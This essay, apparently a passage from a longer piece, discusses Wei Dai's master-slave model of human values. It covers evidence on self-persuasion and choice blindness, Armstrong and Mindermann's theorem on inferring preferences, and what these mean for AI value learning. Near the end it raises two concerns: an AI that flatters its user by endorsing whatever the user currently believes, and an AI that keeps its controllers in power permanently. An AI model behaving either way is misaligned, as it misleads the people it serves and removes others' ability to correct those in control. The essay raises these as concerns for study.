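A harder test came from competitive debating, where organisers assign the sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides differed by 7 percentage points in how likely they thought facts favouring the motion were to be true, and by 6 points in how likely they thought the motion's supporters were to win in the other rooms. Neither hearing an hour of opposing argument nor a tenfold increase in the reward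 for accuracy removed these gaps. Before the debates, there was only weak evidence that the debaters' assigned side affected which charities they gave money to. Overall, the effects were about a fifth of the average size in earlier laboratory studies.

So people do come to believe what it would be useful to say, and they believe it sincerely enough to lose money on it. This is good evidence for something like C, but much weaker evidence for a master. The participants knew about the €15 or the tournament, so no hidden part of the mind had to supply the goal. The debating study also found a more ordinary cause for part of the effect: debaters think up more arguments for their own side and then don't correct for this. A shift of a few points in someone's opinion of a test score or a European treaty is also a much smaller change than gaining a new terminal value.

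### Reasons for choices nobody made

The other relevant experiments test whether people know why they choose things. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and then to explain the choice while looking at the photograph. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants reported only 13% of the swaps. In the rest, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes a man who praised the earrings of the woman in the swapped photograph, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers named this choice blindness. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented it as a way to revive research into how little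 people know about their own mental processes.

A computerised version in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a similar detection rate of 16.9%. Participants' preferences also shifted towards the faces they had been led to think they chose. The shift lasted for minutes but was gone when the researchers retested them days or weeks later.

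More recent work suggests that many of these people were being polite. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen, and swapped the chosen picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants mentioned about 56% of the swaps during the experiment, and picked out 84% afterwards, when the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs. The ten people who had said nothing during the experiment remembered the swaps as well as everyone else did, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at unswapped ones, even when they made no comment.

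That doesn't refute the original finding. People are more likely to suspect a computer that shows the wrong picture eight times than a person who hands them a photograph, and Grassi and colleagues note that a good conjuring trick gives people a strong reason to accept what they see. Vogel's thesis at Lund University found that people still miss some swaps after being told to look for them, which politeness can't explain. The safest reading is that people do sometimes invent reasons in good faith, but the 13% figure exaggerates how blind they are.

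Even the good-faith cases are odd evidence for a master, because praising the wrong woman's earrings doesn't bring anyone sex, status or power. It looks more like C guessing to fill a gap, which fits Alexander's account of how C produces explanations and requires no strategy.

Johansson, Hall and Gärdenfors (2011), in *Choice blindness and the non-unitary nature of the mind*, think that the experiments support a divided mind, but they raise a problem for the theory of self-deception. If the best way to convince you that I have some preference is to convince myself as well, I may end up really having it, "at all levels of processing". If that happened to the number theorist, no part of the number theorist's mind would still treat mathematics as a means to status.

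### Is "status" too loose to test?

None of these experiments followed anyone long enough to see a new passion develop, the change that Wei Dai thought only a master could explain. A test of that would also need a clear account of the master's goals. When Wei Dai later urged people on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, to pay more attention to status, one commenter objected that writers on LessWrong use the word to explain everything without ever clearly defining it. The reasoning also seemed impossible to disprove, because people who talk about status are taken to care about it, and those who don't are taken to be deceiving themselves.

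Wei Dai mentioned two books, Geoffrey Miller's *Virtue Signaling* and Will Storr's *The Status Game*, but agreed that the subject was not very scientific or well studied and said he would like that to change. He believed in status mainly because some behaviour seemed hard to explain without it, such as communities differing widely in their morals, people dropping their values without any philosophical reason, and whole groups becoming extreme.

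A reply on the forum offered more ordinary explanations. People grow up in different cultures, and they have competing wants, so someone who has concluded that eating meat is wrong sometimes eats a juicy burger anyway. A group can become extreme because its moderates leave, which makes the remaining members more radical on average and leads more moderates to leave. The writer called these amateur takes and thought status did play a small part. But the last example is a good one, because the group grows steadily more extreme without anyone steering it.

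Claims about the master are even harder to test than claims about status, because the master has three other aims. To run a test that the model could fail, a researcher would have to measure people's standing separately from their interests, perhaps by having colleagues rate one another every year. The researcher would then check whether new passions tend to lead towards better prospects before anyone has encouraged them.

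## Could an AI that learns values tell the two apart?

An AI that studied someone closely would have much more data than a researcher with yearly ratings from colleagues. It might know everything the person said and did, and perhaps what every neuron was doing, so one might expect it to find out whether the person has a master and what the master wants.

In the comments under Wei Dai's post, Mitchell Porter objected that a physical description of a person contains no preferences, and that any statement about what the person wants is an interpretation of the physical facts. Wei Dai replied that an AI could make the interpretation by brute force, searching all possible implementations, including flawed ones, of all possible utility functions for one that matches the person.

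It is hard to decide what counts as a flaw. A chess program that loses every game might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well, and a complete search would find both explanations. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, criticised Wei Dai's proposal at the time, and eight years later two researchers stated this weakness precisely.

### Four explanations of one politician

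Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out people's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person with two mathematical objects. The reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's good sense and all their biases. If $\pi$ is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then a planner and a reward function explain the person when

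$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI knows $\pi$ perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by watching. It can't learn more by asking questions either, because the answers are also behaviour.

Their first result is that any reward function can explain any behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

Suppose Wei Dai's altruistic politician faces only two situations. They help the poor while seeking office and protect their own position once in office. At least four explanations fit this behavior.

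| What the politician wants | How the politician plans |
|---|---|
| Power | Makes the best choice both times |
| To help the poor | Makes the best choice at first, then gives in to temptation |
| To lose power | Makes the worst choice both times |
| Nothing | Does these two things regardless |

The first row describes a competent master with a deceived slave, and the second describes someone sincere but weak-willed. An AI that believed the first explanation would help the politician stay in office, while one that believed the second would help them resist the temptations of office. The last two rows are absurd, but the behaviour doesn't rule them out.

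When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any successful explanation can generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But adding a few lines to the shortest program for the behaviour turns it into an absurd explanation like the one in the last row. In another absurd explanation, the person gets one point for whatever they do in each situation and none for anything else, and a planner picks the action with the highest score. Both are therefore among the simplest explanations available.

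Sensible explanations have a further problem. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. An AI that relied on simplicity couldn't tell what someone wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of every human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer has a very short program.

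Two accounts of what the politician wants may predict the same behaviour forever, but an AI will act differently depending on which it adopts. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where it makes no practical difference which of two theories you use if they will always make the same predictions. The possible losses are large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that, whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. Without assumptions about how the person plans, the AI can't rule that reward function out.

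The result should also make us suspicious of explanations that involve a master. In the two-situation example, the power explanation works the same way as the absurd one that awards a point for whatever the person does. Any conduct can be attributed to a perfect hidden strategist if the observer infers the strategist's goal from that conduct. An AI built to assume that people plan well would probably find masters everywhere, even in people who just have bad habits.

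The theorem is about behaviour, so a brain scan could still help. In Wei Dai's agent, a scan would reveal one part that keeps track of the agent's standing and rewrites another part's interests. That would be good evidence that the politician isn't merely weak-willed. But the AI couldn't learn from the scan which of the two parts to work for, and Porter's objection still applies to that question.

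Armstrong and Mindermann see this problem as a version of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. The AI's designers must supply what the paper calls normative assumptions about what rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. The two researchers don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions, and a few of these might be enough for an AI to learn the rest from data.

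This is encouraging for ordinary cases, such as a chess player who overlooks a threat, because nearly everyone would say that the player wanted to win. It is less encouraging for the politician, whom some people would call a hypocrite and others a good person corrupted by power. An AI that learned to judge motives as people do would learn this disagreement too.

### Building a utility function out of fragments

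If observation can't settle what a person's preferences are, designers might build a set of preferences instead of looking for a finished one. Stuart Armstrong took this approach in a research agenda that Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces. The AI would do most of the inference about what someone wants, but people would first give it the assumptions, definitions and method for combining the results.

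The AI starts with partial preferences, which *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains are like simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The number theorist, picturing a particular party, might prefer to spend the evening on a proof. Some partial preferences are about other preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. The AI sorts them all by level and combines them from the top down, revising its procedure after each level, until it has a utility function over whole histories of the world. Armstrong calls this synthesising the function, because he doesn't think it is already there to be learned.

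This deals with some of the inconsistency in the slave that worried Wei Dai. If the number theorist wants to remain loyal to old interests, the AI can give that wish priority over a sudden enthusiasm for politics. But the wish to remain loyal is also one of the slave's values, and the master can change it.

Kaj Sotala, another value learning researcher, made a similar objection to the agenda. He borrowed Sarah Constantin's comparison of the mind to a game in which a player controls a character. The character is everything we consciously experience, including our tastes and our sense of who we are, and the player is the hidden layer that shapes it. Sotala identified the player with the brain's underlying learning machinery, which keeps revising the character as circumstances change. For instance, it might give a new parent parental values or an undecided student a passion for an unexpected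 subject.

Sotala thought everything in Armstrong's synthesis came from the character. Armstrong had argued that people's values are underdetermined, partly because their answers to political questions can depend on the order of the questions. Sotala replied that a political opinion is often a strategy for getting something else. A different order brings different information to mind and so leads to a different strategy, while the deeper aim stays the same. Similarly, he said, a person might wish to be more generous because their brain has learned that other people admire generosity.

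One commenter questioned whether leaving out the player was a mistake, since we get to decide which values to act on and the commenter, speaking as a character, didn't particularly care what the player wanted.

Sotala answered with a deliberately silly example. Someone feels unsafe, and part of their brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety. They consciously believe the world should contain as much cheesecake as possible, and they have elaborate theories to justify this. An AI learns the conscious goal and fills the world with cheesecake. The person still feels unsafe and starts to find their theories unconvincing.

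This is a good reason for a character to take an interest in the player, but it doesn't show that the player's aims have any authority of their own. The cheesecake lover has made a mistake by their own standards, because they expected to feel safe and didn't. Ordinary extrapolation might correct that, since they would probably drop the goal if they understood where it came from. The number theorist may not have made any such mistake, because they wanted theorems for their own sake and would have got them.

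Another commenter thought the cheesecake case didn't fit the player at all. The brain has learned the unconscious belief that cheesecake brings safety, and people can often uncover such beliefs by asking themselves what they expect to happen. The commenter preferred to think of many less conscious strategies alongside the self that a person identifies with. If that is right, an AI could discover a good deal by helping people question themselves, though this method wouldn't reveal a master that the slave can't detect.

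### Does the player want anything?

The master in Wei Dai's model has four fixed aims, so an AI that served it would have definite goals. Sotala could not find equally definite goals in the player. He considered therapists' lists of the feelings people try hardest to avoid, such as feeling alone, helpless or worthless. But an AI could prevent those feelings by wireheading. The brain also seems to learn when to produce them, sometimes to drive itself towards a goal, so avoiding them can't be its only purpose.

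Sotala also doubted whether it made sense to say that the player has values, since we don't say that a neuron values firing. Only the character can think about things like wireheading or human extinction; the learning machinery has no concept of them. He came to suspect that what we call human values belong partly to both levels, and said he was confused about how to combine them.

One reader suggested giving the player enough pleasure to keep it content and then satisfying the character's other preferences. Sotala worried that a contented player might stop updating the person, who might then never develop new interests or even form new habits after moving house. This resembles whpearson's worry about the boy and his Xbox, except that here the AI would stop the person's growth by satisfying the player instead of overruling it.

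Sotala's earlier paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), gives an AI a more definite target. Sotala argues that preferences are a poor definition of values because they record only which option someone picks. He cites a test in which young children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, even though they understand they will get the tray with two. An AI that looked only at their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

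He proposes instead that values are concepts the brain has formed from situations that brought rewards. People come to value these things for their own sake, and the brain may record how much it values them partly in the good or bad feelings that go with them. He gives more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, because the brain handles the two separately and wanting something without liking it looks more like a compulsion.

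On this definition, number theory is a real value of the number theorist even if it began as a way to win applause. The definition therefore favours the slave, even though the slave's values have a history. The timing problem remains because the rewards continue and the concepts are still changing.

More radically, the AI might not need to take its values from anybody's mind. A participant in *Dialogue*, a recent conversation about whether "good" is a natural concept that an AI could discover, proposes that frontier language models have already grasped what it means to be good, and don't merely mirror human values. If so, nobody would have to extract a utility function from the politician. But a good AI that wanted to help the politician would still have to decide which part of them to help. It might judge this better than its designers, but they would have to decide whether to trust it.

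### Wei Dai on status since 2018

Wei Dai has kept using the idea behind the model, though more to explain how people behave than to test proposals for AI. When another LessWrong user called status a largely harmful motive in 2018, Wei Dai replied that many good motives, including altruism and intellectual curiosity, seem to have deep links to status. Since we probably can't get rid of the desire for status, he thought we should design social norms and institutions to get the most good out of it.

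The other user brought up the master-slave model but accepted only part of it. They distinguished what they actually wanted from what they would like to want. They thought something like a master could interfere with their actual wants and make them play a game when they would rather be reading a research paper. But they thought it had no access to what they would like to want, which governed their big decisions, so they couldn't suddenly abandon mathematics for politics as the number theorist does. They also admitted that once they had written a post, at least 70% of their concern was about how it would make them look.

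This is a reasonable report of how one mind seems from the inside, and it may be true. But it can't refute the model, because the number theorist, who doesn't know about the master, would say the same.

In 2021 Wei Dai expressed empathy for people who, like his number theorist, leave old interests for causes. By then he was applying the idea to real people as well as to a toy example.

A harsher use of the idea appeared in a December 2025 discussion of whether it matters which country builds superintelligent AI first. Someone argued that communism, for all its faults, leads most of its adherents to sincerely want a pleasant society. A reply offered a "darker interpretation" in which nearly everyone's subconscious goal is power and status, and utopian ideologies are tools for getting them. On this view, communists are more deluded than other people about their own motives, rather than better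 intentioned. The reply cited the Chinese Communist Party's many internal purges, which often relied on confessions obtained by torture.

The purges fit this interpretation, but they also fit a simpler one in which ruthless people are better at rising through a ruthless party. The simpler interpretation doesn't require a hidden part of anyone's mind to change their values. Choosing leaders carefully helps much more if the problem is which people reach the top than if power changes the values of whoever holds it.

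### Plans that depend on people

Some proposals for a good long-run future rely on people thinking harder about what they value. Wei Dai recently answered one on the EA Forum that called for helping people do this and organising public deliberation so that better arguments win over time. He objected that people disagree about which arguments are better, that most lack the ability or the philosophical background to reflect well, and that AI may make things worse. He thought a solution might need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well.

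He then added that morality is largely a status game, and that people avoid discussing this because it is bad for their status. Nobody wants to admit to holding a moral view to gain status. He feared that this might stay true even if philosophy and technology advanced. His interview with the research group Forethought, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, also covers how status games distort morally important decisions.

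Reflection is a problem in this model because the slave does the reflecting. Even if it examines its values honestly, it starts from the ones it was given, and the master may replace them if its conclusions threaten the person's standing. Anonymous deliberation might help, since nobody would gain or lose admirers by reaching a particular conclusion, but it wouldn't undo the effect that years of seeking admiration had already had on the participants' values. How much this matters depends on how strong the effect is, and the experiments on self-deception found shifts of only a few percentage points.

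Wei Dai has a similar worry about people who work on the dangers of AI. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he considers a possible movement to tackle problems such as AI-assisted manipulation and the concentration of power. He fears that its members' livelihoods and status would come to depend on having what they think are good solutions, even though some of the problems may be unsolvable in the time available.

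Other plans put a powerful AI under the control of people everyone trusts. Choosing sincere altruists might not be enough to make this safe, because Wei Dai's politician would pass any test of sincerity and could still lose the altruism once in power. An AI that could keep its controllers in office permanently would make their power more secure than any politician's has ever been. If the model is even partly right, whether other people can still remove the controllers matters more than how good the controllers are when they take over. That fits Wei Dai's 2018 advice about institutions, which can put the desire for status to good use only while the people in charge still need somebody's approval.

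Giving the hard thinking to AI might not avoid these problems, because an AI that learned to please its user would have a strong incentive to endorse whatever the user currently believes. It could assure the number theorist at 30 that mathematics matters most, and at 50 that it was a waste of time. A participant on the EA Forum argued that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already reasons better about philosophy and has better starting values than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public. Wei Dai replied that AIs could give very different answers to different people, and wondered what Grok, the model from Musk's AI company, tells Musk about philosophy.
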